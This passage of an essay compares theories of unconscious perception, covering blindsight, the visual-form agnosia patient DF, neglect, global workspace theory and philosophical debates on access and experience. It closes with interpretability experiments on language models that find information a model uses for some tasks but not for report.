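|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Eye movements, pointing, grasping | Grasping, card posting | Grip partly resists the illusion (disputed) | Hand avoids unreported obstacles | No data |
| Action after a delay | DB's pointing survived, SJ's grip scaling did not | Posting survived; grip scaling did not, with the block gone | Illusion affects the grip | One patient's grasp failed, with the object gone | No data |
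| Priming | Unseen square speeds the response to a seen one | No data | No data | By category and meaning | Face affects the response to a name |
| Bodily response | Pupils, facial muscles | No data | No data | No data | Skin conductance |
| Forced-choice guess | Above chance for many features | Fails for width and shape | Follows the illusion | "Same or different" often accurate, identity often at chance | At chance or slightly above |
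| Opposite answer on request | GY failed | No data | No data | Some patients gave the forbidden name | No data |
| Unprompted use | Rare | Avoids obstacles while reaching | Everyday grasping | Avoids obstacles while reaching | No data |
| Report | None, or "something happened" | None | Follows the illusion | Returns with a cue or without a competitor | None, apart from brief recoveries |

Most columns combine results from several people. DB pointed accurately after a delay and GY failed to give the opposite answer, but we cannot tell whether one patient would show both results. The table has no result for DF or for prosopagnosia on giving the opposite answer, and one would help a great deal in choosing between the explanations.

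According to Dehaene and Naccache, Gentilucci and his colleagues (1996) found that the illusion hardly affected healthy people's grip when they reached at once, but did affect it when they had to wait. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the accurate measurement was unconscious and could not last through the delay.

They also wrote in 2001 that people with blindsight never start a visually guided action in the blind field of their own accord, and that all patients with spared unconscious processing seem to have a similar limitation. Block (1995) likewise thought that people with blindsight seem unable to use the information in reasoning or to control their actions rationally. TN's walk down the corridor is a partial exception because, as the survey *Unconscious knowledge* points out, nobody asked him to go round the obstacles. But he thought he was just walking along a hallway, so the walk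 does not show that he could take an obstacle into account when planning.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the explanations:

- Does the surviving pathway do the same job in healthy people? If it does, and report depends on a different pathway, the patient has probably kept one route and lost the other.
- Can the information serve an arbitrary new task? Information in the workspace should be available for uses the person has never practised.
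- Does a cue alone restore the report? If so, a working path to report must still exist.
- Does the information outlast the stimulus? A route with no store of its own should lose it quickly.

In 2026 Dehaene and Naccache again recommended tests of conscious access in which people have to work against an automatic response or connect events across a gap in time.

**Healthy people.** The comparison with healthy people is clearest for DF's grasping. Healthy people use the same dorsal area to grasp and can grasp things they barely see. In *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, the philosopher Berit Brogaard (2011) describes an experiment by Goodale and Kelly Murphy (1997) in which people grasped rectangular blocks placed between 5 and 70 degrees from the line of sight. At 70 degrees the blocks looked blurry and were hard to tell apart, but people grasped them about as well as they did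 at 5 degrees.

Grasping in healthy people does not depend on this route alone, however. *Conscious Vision for Action Versus Unconscious Vision for Action?* (Brogaard, 2011) describes an experiment in which McIntosh and Lashley (2008) asked people to pick up two familiar brands of matchbox, one large and one small, then substituted a shrunken copy of the large box and an enlarged copy of the small one. The size people expected affected how they opened their hands and how far they reached, so memory also contributes to a grasp.

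In blindsight, the answer depends on the type of response. The colliculus helps direct everyone's eyes, but healthy people name colours with the help of V1, and the route that bypasses V1 may grow stronger after injury. In neglect and prosopagnosia, the surviving pathway seems to be the ordinary one for recognising pictures and faces. That pathway normally also leads to report, so this test gives no evidence of a separate route for priming.

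**A new task.** Pressing the correct key is not enough to pass this test, because a conscious instruction can prepare the response in advance. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which healthy people responded with one hand to numbers larger than five and with the other to smaller ones. A masked number activated their motor cortex in preparation for a response, even though they did not consciously see it.

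Anthony Marcel (1998) gave GY and another blindsight patient, TP, two tasks. In one, a letter appeared on the blind side and they had to find it among six letters on the sighted side. In the other, they had to guess which row contained letters with similar strokes. Both patients scored above chance on both tasks, but only after several training trials. Brogaard concludes that information about the letter must have reached working memory. Comparing an unseen letter with six visible ones seems to require more than a prepared link between a stimulus and a key press. But the training may have taught the patients to use a simple cue, such as the angle of a stroke. GY also failed the exclusion task.

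People with neglect can compare an unreported picture with one they see, but they have trouble avoiding its name. DF failed even a simple version of the test, since she could grasp a block with her finger and thumb but could not use them to show how wide it was.

Cues work best in neglect, where a warning sound can remove the delay in noticing things on the left. Dehaene and Naccache explain this by contrasting neglect with a blind patch caused by retinal damage. In neglect, visual processing is largely intact but the attention that would amplify its results is missing, whereas retinal damage leaves attention intact but with no signal to amplify. This difference would also explain why people with retinal damage know they have a blind patch, while people with neglect often do not realise that anything is wrong.

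A hint about a shared profession restored PV's ability to name faces, but only briefly. DF cannot tell how wide a block is, however long she looks directly at it. People with blindsight often know when a stimulus will appear and still do not see it. Practice may help more than a cue. Brogaard reports that after three months of training, a group of patients made 25% more correct guesses and said they were more aware of the right answer.

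The results on whether information survives a delay are the least decisive. SJ lost information about width after a delay and DB kept information about position, but DB may have had less to remember. In neglect, the priming experiments covered only short gaps. People with prosopagnosia preferred some faces they could not identify, or learned them more easily, but this may depend on what Dehaene calls latent knowledge, stored in the connections between neurons.

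### Routes that bypass the workspace

DF's grasping is the best evidence for a separate route, because the dorsal stream also guides grasping in healthy people and damage to it causes roughly the opposite problem. According to the neuronal theory, if a block's width had been broadcast, she should have been able to show the width with her fingers as well as grasp the block.

Brogaard agrees that this information is never broadcast, and she thinks it cannot even enter working memory. When she reaches for a cup, she can feel the cup and notice her arm moving, but she cannot tell in advance how wide her fingers will open or what path her hand will take. A literal translation of the dorsal stream's instructions would give distances in millimetres and the hand's speed at each moment, but people teach grasping by demonstrating it, never by giving such measurements.

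One objection is that people are aware of some of the properties the dorsal stream computes. For example, a tilted bracelet looks oval from where the viewer stands, even though the viewer also sees that it is round. Brogaard replies that this information comes from early visual areas that feed both streams, and that only information from the later, parietal stages stays out of working memory. Another objection is that parietal damage can cause neglect, which affects awareness of space. She suggests that the parietal lobe may send signals that help the ventral stream produce conscious vision, while the signals it uses to guide the hand remain unconscious.

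Workspace theorists can explain some blindsight in the same way. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* presents a formal model in which processors compete to broadcast their information but can also pass it directly to each other. If an injury stops visual processors from entering the competition, they can still send information to the processor that controls walking. A machine built this way would then walk around obstacles without being aware that it could see, as TN did.

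According to Brogaard, Milner and Goodale proposed a similar explanation of guesses in 1995. They suggested that a patient might guess where a stimulus was by using unconscious cues from the movement the brain was preparing. This could work for position, but GY could name colours, and it is hard to see what movement would reveal a colour.

### Guesses, meanings and partial broadcast

Blindsight is the best case for partial broadcast, because information from the blind field reaches so many different consumers. Patients can point to a stimulus, name it, press a key for it or, in DB's case, locate it after four seconds. Brogaard holds that making a guess broadcasts information about the stimulus to working memory, where the patient can use it to report an answer. She thinks the distinctly visual part of the experience is missing. On her account, blindsight and DF's grasping therefore need different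 explanations, although both involve unconscious visual processing.

If she is right, GY's failure to give the opposite answer is puzzling, because he could have silently guessed where the pattern was and then named the other place. Perhaps the guess reached his workspace only when he committed to an answer. But then only his choice was broadcast, and the visual information that led to it could have reached it by a separate route.

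In neglect and prosopagnosia, meaning also affects several systems. An unnoticed picture can help a person recognise a related word or complete the first letters of its name, and an unidentified face can affect decisions about names as well as skin responses. Dehaene and Naccache also cite a recording by Renault and colleagues (1989) from a patient who denied recognising any familiar faces. Those faces nevertheless produced an earlier and stronger P300, a brain wave that is suppressed when people miss a stimulus during the attentional blink, according to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*. This could mean that familiarity had entered the workspace without reaching speech. But the patient consciously saw the faces, which might explain the wave itself, and unconscious recognition could have changed its size and timing.

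Information can reach several consumers without being broadcast, because activity can travel along a chain of specialised systems without igniting the workspace, as it did in Dehaene and Naccache's simulation. Word priming and a prepared key press could both happen this way. To demonstrate a broadcast, researchers would need to find the information in a system with no ready-made link to the one that produced it, or see a person use it for a task that no existing chain could perform.

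Testing two responses on the same trial would also help. An experimenter could flash a light in a patient's blind field and ask the patient to point to it and name its position, varying the order of the two responses. If both draw on one broadcast, they should tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same trials. Such matching errors would be weaker evidence for a single broadcast than independent errors would be for separate routes, because noise in the eye or an early visual area could affect both responses, and the patient might base the second on the first.

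### One weak signal

A weak signal could explain many of these cases without a separate route or a partial broadcast. In Farah's model of face recognition and in the criterion account of blindsight, the same signal can be strong enough for priming or a guess but too weak for a report. The finding that training improved both guesses and awareness fits this explanation well, since a stronger signal should help with both.

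A single weak signal does not explain DF's performance. She had trouble choosing between two blocks in plain view, yet her grip scaled with their width almost as well as other people's. If one weak signal served both tasks, her grip should have been poor too. Dehaene and Naccache make a similar point about blindsight. Some patients point as accurately as healthy people, so the information they use is not always degraded. But accurate pointing shows only that the signal for position is good. The same patients may have a much poorer signal for shape or colour.

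Patients who report some awareness may still not be aware of the information that guides their behaviour. Brogaard argues that the scale Overgaard and colleagues used with GR measured how clear her experience was but did not establish what she was aware of.

Several cases fit more than one explanation. Dehaene and Naccache offer two for blindsight. The information may stay in structures that have no workspace neurons, such as the colliculus, which would make blindsight a case of a separate route. Or it may reach cortical areas such as V5 but produce activity there that is too weak and brief to form a loop with the workspace.

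In neglect, an unnoticed picture may reach the systems that process meaning because it was partly broadcast, or because those systems work before attention is needed. The effect of cues and the patients' trouble avoiding the picture's name both favour the second explanation. For faces, a weak signal best explains priming and the brief recoveries, but BP's normal priming without the usual skin response suggests that the signal also divides into branches. So a patient could have both a weak signal and separate routes.

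### Availability, clout and cases with no clear answer

Philosophers disagree about whether information must be used, or only be available for use, to count as conscious. In *Availability*, Chalmers (1997) proposes that the information in conscious experience is directly available to control a wide range of behaviour, especially deliberate behaviour, but does not have to be in use. For example, someone who suddenly notices a drill that has been running for some time could have used the sound all along. Chalmers treats speech only as a rough guide to availability.

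On this account, whether other deliberate behaviour could have used the information directly matters more than whether the patient could report it. Other deliberate behaviour could not have directly used DF's information about width or the location GY could not avoid naming. Extinction is less clear, because attention can make the picture on the left reportable, as it can for the drill, but the patient may be unable to turn attention to it without help.

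Chalmers also thinks that many mechanisms, rather than a single module, probably make information available, and that the global workspace and Farah's high-quality representations might be different parts of the process. If he is right, an injury could disable one mechanism and leave another working. That would make something like partial broadcast easy to explain, but there would be no single channel for the information to enter.

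In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that information is conscious only if it goes on to have the usual effects on the rest of the brain, and that being available to have them is not enough. He compares consciousness to fame, or more exactly to political influence, which he calls "clout". He imagines a first-time novelist who is about to appear on a magazine cover and on television when an earthquake takes over the news. Everything needed for fame is in place, but the novelist does not become famous.

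Dennett describes the stimuli that patients miss in extinction as strong losers in a competition, which leave traces of their influence but never become reportable. In his account, influence comes in degrees, so information can affect some systems and not others. But the account does not by itself explain how the information reached those systems. An unnoticed picture could gain a little influence through a weak broadcast or through a direct link to the systems that process meaning.

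Peter Carruthers rejects the comparison with fame because a person can always become slightly more famous. He argues that entry into the workspace and conscious experience are both all-or-nothing, in *2. The Global Workspace*, a blog post about his book *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), and in the discussion below it. His later post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* lists information in the dorsal stream among the standard examples of unconscious perception. But when a reader asked about people with various brain injuries, Carruthers replied that for some of them there is no fact of the matter about whether they have conscious experience. He says that workspace theory applies to these people only to a degree, while experience does not come in degrees.

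Simon, in a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, sees a tension between these claims and suggests how to resolve it. The all-or-nothing rule could apply only to beings who are definitely conscious, so that each of their mental states would be either definitely conscious or definitely not. DF and GY can reason, plan and talk about most things, so the rule should cover them. Information about the width of DF's block would then be either in her workspace or outside it, even if researchers could not tell which. The cases without an answer would be those of people whose injuries had damaged much of the system that receives broadcasts.

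Carruthers's critics have mostly focused on his claims about animals. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, argues that the same reasoning would leave no facts about human consciousness either. Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard. Carruthers assumes that science could never overturn the intuition that experience has no degrees, but expects it to overturn the intuition that there is always a definite answer about whether something is conscious. Birch's objection matters for patients too, because if either intuition could be wrong, some of the information they cannot report might be conscious to a degree.

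### Can ignition produce a partial broadcast?

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) allow the contents of the workspace to vary in intensity, but say that their presence should be all-or-nothing. On this view, a stimulus cannot partly enter the workspace, but it could enter with some of its details missing. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* describes a version of workspace theory in which the colour, shape and meaning of a stimulus can each become conscious separately.

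GY might then be aware that something had moved but not of its direction. All the usual consumers would receive this information, so the broadcast would be complete but contain very little. This account would fit SL, who could tell that stripes had appeared without knowing their orientation, but it would not explain a correct guess about the missing detail.

Other researchers think awareness comes in degrees. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception* presents evidence that a whole experience can be faint, not just missing some features. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* asks how an all-or-nothing theory can explain people who have some confidence in their answer about a stimulus they say they did not see. But *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* warns that current methods cannot distinguish faint awareness from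 full awareness of something faint. Even if awareness has degrees, a faint signal might reach every consumer weakly rather than reach only some of them.

The neuronal theory may have more room for partial broadcast in the strict sense than it first appears. Dehaene and Naccache think that information stays in the brain area that produced it, rather than being copied into a central store, and that long-distance connections make it available elsewhere. An injury might cut the connections from one area to speech and spare those to memory or movement. DF could then lose the ability to report shape but still be able to report colour. But workspace neurons are also connected to one another, so the information could probably reach speech indirectly unless the injury had cut those paths as well.

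Split-brain patients come closer to fitting this description. Surgeons have cut the fibres between their hemispheres, and Dehaene and Naccache note that the speaking left hemisphere will invent a plausible but false reason for something the right hemisphere made the person do. The information behind the action had reached systems in the right hemisphere but not speech. This may still not be a partial broadcast. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache compare the two hemispheres to two workspaces that sometimes disagree. If each hemisphere has its own workspace, the information may have been fully broadcast within one of them.

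Failed ignition could let a consumer pick up information briefly. In Dehaene and Naccache's simulation, the workspace's response to a stimulus just below the threshold varied in strength and length from one attempt to the next. But such a brief response could not explain how information remained useful for several seconds.

Brain scans of people with blindsight give some evidence against a partial broadcast. Derrien and colleagues report that part of the frontal cortex was active in type 2 blindsight, when patients had some awareness, but not in type 1. If type 1 guesses depended on an ignited workspace, one would expect activity there too. The difference might instead come from preparing to say "I was aware of something". Carruthers points out that in healthy people, frontal activity distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli even when they all have to guess an orientation, or when they don't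 have to respond. Scanning people with blindsight while they watched without responding would show whether the same is true of them.

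## Whether unreported information might still be experienced

If information about the width of DF's block never entered the workspace, she was not conscious of it on Dehaene and Naccache's account. But they may be wrong about what consciousness requires. She might have experienced the width in some form that she could not report or use for anything except grasping.

In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?*, the philosopher Wayne Wu sets out the usual argument that unreported information is not experienced. A patient's hand reliably adjusts to some feature of an object, so she must see the feature. Because she denies seeing it, and researchers trust her report, they conclude that she sees it unconsciously.

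That conclusion depends on her denial being good evidence about the particular visual information that guides her hand. Neuropsychologists test a patient's language, attention and memory before relying on them, but Wu points out that they have no comparable test for introspection, which an injury could also damage. Even an accurate judgement about one part of her vision may not be evidence about another part. This worry, unlike the one about faint vision in blindsight, would remain even if patients reported everything they could.

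### Block's case for experience without access

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) discusses a person who at first doesn't notice the noise of a drill. He thinks the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only on noticing it. Chalmers, who also discusses the example, thinks the noise was available throughout, so he does not count it as experience without access. Block also imagines an animal whose injury has destroyed its capacity for reasoning and rational action but spared whatever produces experience. He presents this as a possibility, not a known case.

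Block later relied on an experiment by George Sperling, described in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. People briefly saw a grid of letters and felt that they had seen all of them, but could name only three to five. If a cue picked out one row after the grid had gone, they could still name letters from that row, whichever it was, so information about every letter had outlasted the grid. Block concludes that people experienced all the letters but had access to only a few.

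Workspace theorists can reply that the other letters were preconscious until the cue drew attention to them. The feeling of having seen every letter favours Block, but it might be only a sense that the grid was full of letters. *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* (Brown, 2014) defends a theory on which an experience requires a thought that represents the person as being in a certain state. If that is right, every experience involves a kind of access.

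Asking people cannot settle whether they experience information they don't report, because anyone who reports an experience has access to it. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett imagine a person whose early visual areas still produce an experience but have lost every connection through which the person could access it. The person would deny having the experience, and nothing else could reveal it, so Cohen and Dennett argue that no evidence could ever support Block's claim.

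Wu replies that this counts equally against the opposite claim. To show that experience requires access, an experimenter would have to remove the access and check that the experience had gone, but removing access also removes the means of checking. Similarly, nobody can check whether a fridge light goes off when the door is shut by opening the door. We know that it does from the fridge's design, but we have no such knowledge of how the brain produces experience. According to *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, Overgaard takes the more moderate view that experience without access is possible in theory but very hard to demonstrate.

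Yoni Amir and colleagues played people several sounds and gradually turned them off until only a steady background noise remained (described by Eisenkoeck, 2023, in *Cognitive psychology*). Some people denied hearing the noise but noticed a change when it stopped. Amir's team concluded that these people had experienced the noise without knowing it. But their auditory systems might have registered the noise unconsciously, with only the change becoming conscious. Similarly, an unseen square can speed up a blindsight patient's responses, but this doesn't show that the patient experienced the square.

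Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, suggests a less direct approach. People first knew water as a liquid, but once they understood what it was, they could also identify it in other forms. Researchers might likewise start with experiences that people report, find the process underlying them, and then look for that process where people report nothing. But every reported experience also involves whatever makes it reportable. If researchers decided that the underlying process was ignition, they would classify DF's information about width as unconscious, but they would have assumed this rather than shown it.

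### Does experience steer the hand?

Milner and Goodale hold that people can be conscious of a movement but never of the visual information that controls it. Clark (2001), in *Visual experience and motor action*, used their work to challenge the natural assumption that what we consciously see directly guides our fine movements. He later discussed an alternative in *What reaching teaches*, in which experience helps a person plan, choose a target and decide what kind of action to take. A largely separate, unconscious process then controls the movement.

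Morgan Wallhagen (2007) objected that DF may experience shapes. Kozuch's *Dislocation, not dissociation* quotes Wallhagen's argument that anyone who sees colours and textures must also see shapes, at least as the edges of the coloured areas. On this view, DF cannot report a shape because she cannot apply a concept to her experience of it.

DF's own description of her vision counts against this. Milner told Kozuch that she says objects "seem to run into each other". A person could see patches of colour without seeing definite edges between them. DF also has the concepts she would need, since she can recognise things by touch and show a width of five centimetres with her eyes closed. She still failed when she tried to show a block's width with her fingers, which didn't require her to name anything. If Wallhagen replied that showing a width also requires a judgement about it, the supposed experience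 would affect nothing that DF says, judges or copies, and Clark can explain her grasping without it.

Christopher Mole proposes that DF experiences the slot's angle only while she is acting, in a form she might express as "this way round". This fits the finding that she named blocks more accurately while grasping them. Brogaard instead attributes that finding to information that passed from the dorsal stream into the ventral stream and changed form on the way.

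Clark mainly replies to proposals of hidden experience that people experience something only if they can use it directly in reasoned action. Kozuch doubts that a claim about how to use the concept of experience can settle whether DF has hidden experiences. He also thinks Clark's condition would allow many of them, because it requires only that the information be available, and people can fail to notice available information.

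Kozuch prefers an anatomical argument. He says that even if DF does experience shapes, the experience cannot be guiding her grasp, because the areas that produce conscious vision are separate from those that drive the hand. But researchers rely heavily on people's reports to identify the areas that produce conscious vision, and Wu questions whether those reports provide any evidence about the dorsal stream.

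### What DF's denial is about

Wu borrows an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To judge whether she sees her keys on a table, a person does what she would do to judge whether they are there: she looks for them, then puts "I see" or "I don't see" in front of the answer. Both judgements need visual attention and concepts, and on Milner and Goodale's theory the ventral stream supplies vision for conceptual thought. So when DF says she cannot see the slot's angle, she may be correctly describing what her damaged ventral stream fails to provide. Wu argues that her statement is no better evidence about the dorsal stream than a guess made from another room is about the keys. He says the same about the reports of people with blindsight, whose ventral stream has lost its normal input from V1.

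Wu once argued for the opposite conclusion, using the Ebbinghaus illusion. If people experienced the size that guides the hand as well as the size they report, a single disc would appear to have two sizes, and he assumed that they would notice. He now thinks that introspection might not reveal the conflict. In *Against Division* he also argued that dorsal information probably contributes to our experience of things as staying in place when we look around. That would not settle whether DF experienced her block's width, because the dorsal stream has several branches and the one that controls grasping might still be unconscious.

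Wu asks philosophers to consider the principle that any visual state guiding an intentional action is conscious, though he does not claim to have established it. If the principle is true, DF is conscious of the width of the blocks she picks up, because she picks them up intentionally.

His argument depends on the dorsal stream having no influence on what DF reports. But grasping a block helped her name its shape, so some of the information apparently affected her reports. She often said she was guessing in such tasks, but this is only weak evidence that she had no experience of the shape because, if Brogaard is right, the information had changed by the time she could report it.

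### What healthy people notice while reaching

Healthy people can describe what they see while they reach, but the hand may react first. *Conscious Vision in Action* (Briscoe and Schwenkler, 2015) describes an experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) in which people reached for a rod when it lit up. Sometimes the light moved to a different rod mid-reach, and people had to call out when they saw it move. Brogaard reports that their hands changed course within 100 milliseconds, but they called out after 420. On some trials, people were surprised to find themselves already lifting the second rod as they called.

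Making a sound takes time, so the difference between those times exaggerates how late people became aware of the change. Even so, the correction began before about 250 milliseconds, which is when Dehaene and Naccache think ignition occurs. If they are right, awareness of the change cannot have started the correction. But people became aware of the change soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show that such information can never be experienced.

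In another experiment that Brogaard describes, people pointed at a light that jumped a second time. Their eyes and hands adjusted to its new position, but they reported no second jump and could not tell which way it had gone. This is less damaging to the ordinary view than it seems, because accurate pointing requires information about where the light is now, not about whether it has moved. People could have seen the light where it ended up without noticing that it had jumped.

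Briscoe and Schwenkler accept that some corrections are unconscious, but they argue that conscious vision sometimes sets the details of a movement, especially an unfamiliar, delicate or difficult one. If so, damage to conscious vision should impair such movements. Zhao, in *Acting on What You are Perceiving*, describes a test in which DF did worse than healthy people at putting her fingers into three holes in a disc. With two holes, she turned her hand almost as accurately as they did, but she often chose the wrong ones, and the opening of her hand did not match the distance between the holes.

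Zhao also cites an experiment in which healthy people threw a beanbag to the far end of a line. An illusion that changed the line's apparent length affected their throws as much as their spoken estimates of the distance. The simplest explanation is that both relied on the same visual information.

Brogaard accepts that conscious vision can affect action, but she denies that people ever experience the dorsal stream's own instructions for a movement. She argues that experience requires access, that access requires some form of short-term memory, and that the dorsal stream has none. DF posted cards accurately after three seconds without seeing the slot, which makes the claim about the dorsal stream's memory less certain. Block rejects the claim that experience requires access, and Wu thinks no experiment has established it.

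### Block's superblindsighter

Block also imagined a case of access without experience, which he calls *superblindsight*. A real blindsight patient guesses when an experimenter asks, usually from a short list of answers. Block's imagined patient has learned to prompt himself. He might suddenly say that he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, although he does not see it. The knowledge would just come to him, as some people just know what time it is. He could reason from it and act on it, but he would say that it was nothing like seeing a line on his sighted side.

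Block uses superblindsight to question an argument about what experience is for. Marcel had remarked that someone with blindsight would not reach for a glass of water on the blind side, even if thirsty. Several writers, including Baars, concluded from the limits of blindsight that consciousness must help make information usable in reasoning and action. But if the patient is right that he experiences nothing, he lacks both experience and access, and the missing access could explain his behaviour by itself. A superblindsighter would have access without visual experience, so if he reached for the glass, he would show that reaching for it did not require visual experience. Block concedes that real patients probably could not make out a glass in the blind field.

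The superblindsighter's workspace would contain the knowledge that there is a line. A workspace theorist could therefore say that the man is conscious of this fact but not of how the line looks, because only the fact was broadcast. Block agrees that the man's thought about the line is conscious, but he claims that the state of the visual system that produces the thought is accessible without being experienced.

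However, this state may not be accessible. Block says that a real patient can reason from the information only after hearing and believing his own guess. The superblindsighter might likewise reason from the thought that comes to him, with no more access than before to the visual state behind it. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) also rejects the example, arguing that a weak disposition should not count as access.

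Block knew of no clear case of superblindsight. The monkey Helen found her way around without prompting, but she had some visual cortex left and may simply have seen. GY sometimes knew that something had appeared without knowing what, but he seemed to have some kind of experience then. In the patients who trained for three months, correct guesses and reported awareness of the right answer increased together. A clear case would be a patient who learned to use information from the blind side without being asked and still said that nothing there looked any different.

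## Language models: information used for some tasks and not for report

Researchers can replace one piece of information in a language model and see which abilities change, but they cannot do this in a patient's brain. They record the model's internal states as it processes a text, alter one of them and run the model again. These experiments have found information that affects what a model writes but not how it answers certain questions. They concern access to information rather than experience, and the main study takes no position on whether language models experience anything.

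### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines which token the model is most likely to write next.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the residual stream that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output:

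J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)], for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which h_final(t′) changes with h_ℓ(t). Both are lists of numbers, so the result is a table of rates, called a Jacobian. E is the average over tokens and over 1,000 passages of text.

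To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this table and convert the result into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's table for turning its final state into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the words that the state makes the model more likely, on average, to write, immediately or later. Averaging matters because something peculiar to one passage might be the only reason a state leads to a word there.

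Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space contains the states made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. Without a limit on the number of directions, they could add up to almost any state, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Meaningful content appears in it about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly represents the next token.

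To find out which outputs depend on something in the J-space, the researchers swap it for something else:

h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

V holds the directions for two words, such as "Spanish" and "French". The two numbers in c measure how much of each direction the state contains, and c′ swaps them. The rest of the state stays the same.

### What depends on the J-space

The J-space is linked to report partly by design, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. But Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other information about a concept could produce a report. They split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the swapped-in concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so on 5% of trials, and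 that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space.

The model uses the J-space in reasoning, although no one designed it to. When the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

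One swap could also affect several uses of the same information. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, swaps worked on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. The failures were concentrated among concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space, so a weak signal is a better explanation than partial broadcast. The lens may also have missed the form in which the model was using the concept.

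### A passage in Spanish

If the J-space works like a global workspace, the model should be able to do routine tasks without it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage, they asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then replaced the true language with another in the J-space.

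When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the researchers inserted a French sentence. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences matched the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while its performance on the other two tasks hardly changed.

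The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks. The model was therefore continuing the passage without relying on information that was in the J-space. Continuing a text does not seem to need that information from the J-space even normally, so this is not partial broadcast. In Baars's account, too, a complete broadcast need not affect every process.

The experiment does not show exactly where the model got the information it used to continue the text. The researchers made the swap only on the tokens of the question, so the passage still contained many signs that it was in Spanish, and the model may have used those. It could have used them to name the language too, but it named the swapped-in language instead.

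Removing J-space content altogether divided the tasks less clearly. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Even when they did this across the widest range of layers, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Translation and summarising also got much worse, although some translation might be automatic for a fluent bilingual person.

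Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass it by definition. The language experiment is a better test because continuing a text seemed automatic before anyone made the swap. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### The length of a line

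A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters it has written so that it breaks each line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 such passages and had it continue the text, say how long a line was, or give the first letter of that number. It did each task correctly on nearly every trial.

In one passage, the line had 46 characters. When the model continued the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at 20 tokens and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of the number spelled out, numbers appeared at even more tokens, and the model answered "F", for "forty-six", without writing the number.

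The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65" and "F" became "S", but the line break did not move. The line break result adds little by itself, because the J-space contained no numbers to replace while the model was continuing the text. The stronger evidence is that numbers appeared in the J-space during the other tasks but not during this one.

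The lens can miss concepts because it detects only those with single-token names. Number words were also among the hardest concepts to swap in the researchers' broadcast test. But the lens did detect the line's length when the model had to answer a question about it, so it can detect such numbers in at least some cases. Either the count was outside the J-space while the model continued the text, or it was there in a form the lens could not detect.

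It is also unclear whether the model, when asked the question, brings the existing count into the J-space or works out the length again. DF's card posting raised the same difficulty. Two tasks can depend on the same fact about the world without using the same internal information, and her hand may have used distances to the slot's edges while her report needed an angle.

Other questions had a similar effect. When the model predicted the next word of a story told in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-space. "Past" did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place.

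### Information about the previous character

In the line-length experiment, asking a question is enough to make the information reportable. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found information that a model does not seem to use even when asked for it directly.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character got four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads facts from a model's internal activity, to identify the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe read the activity in layer 45 at the end of each sentence.

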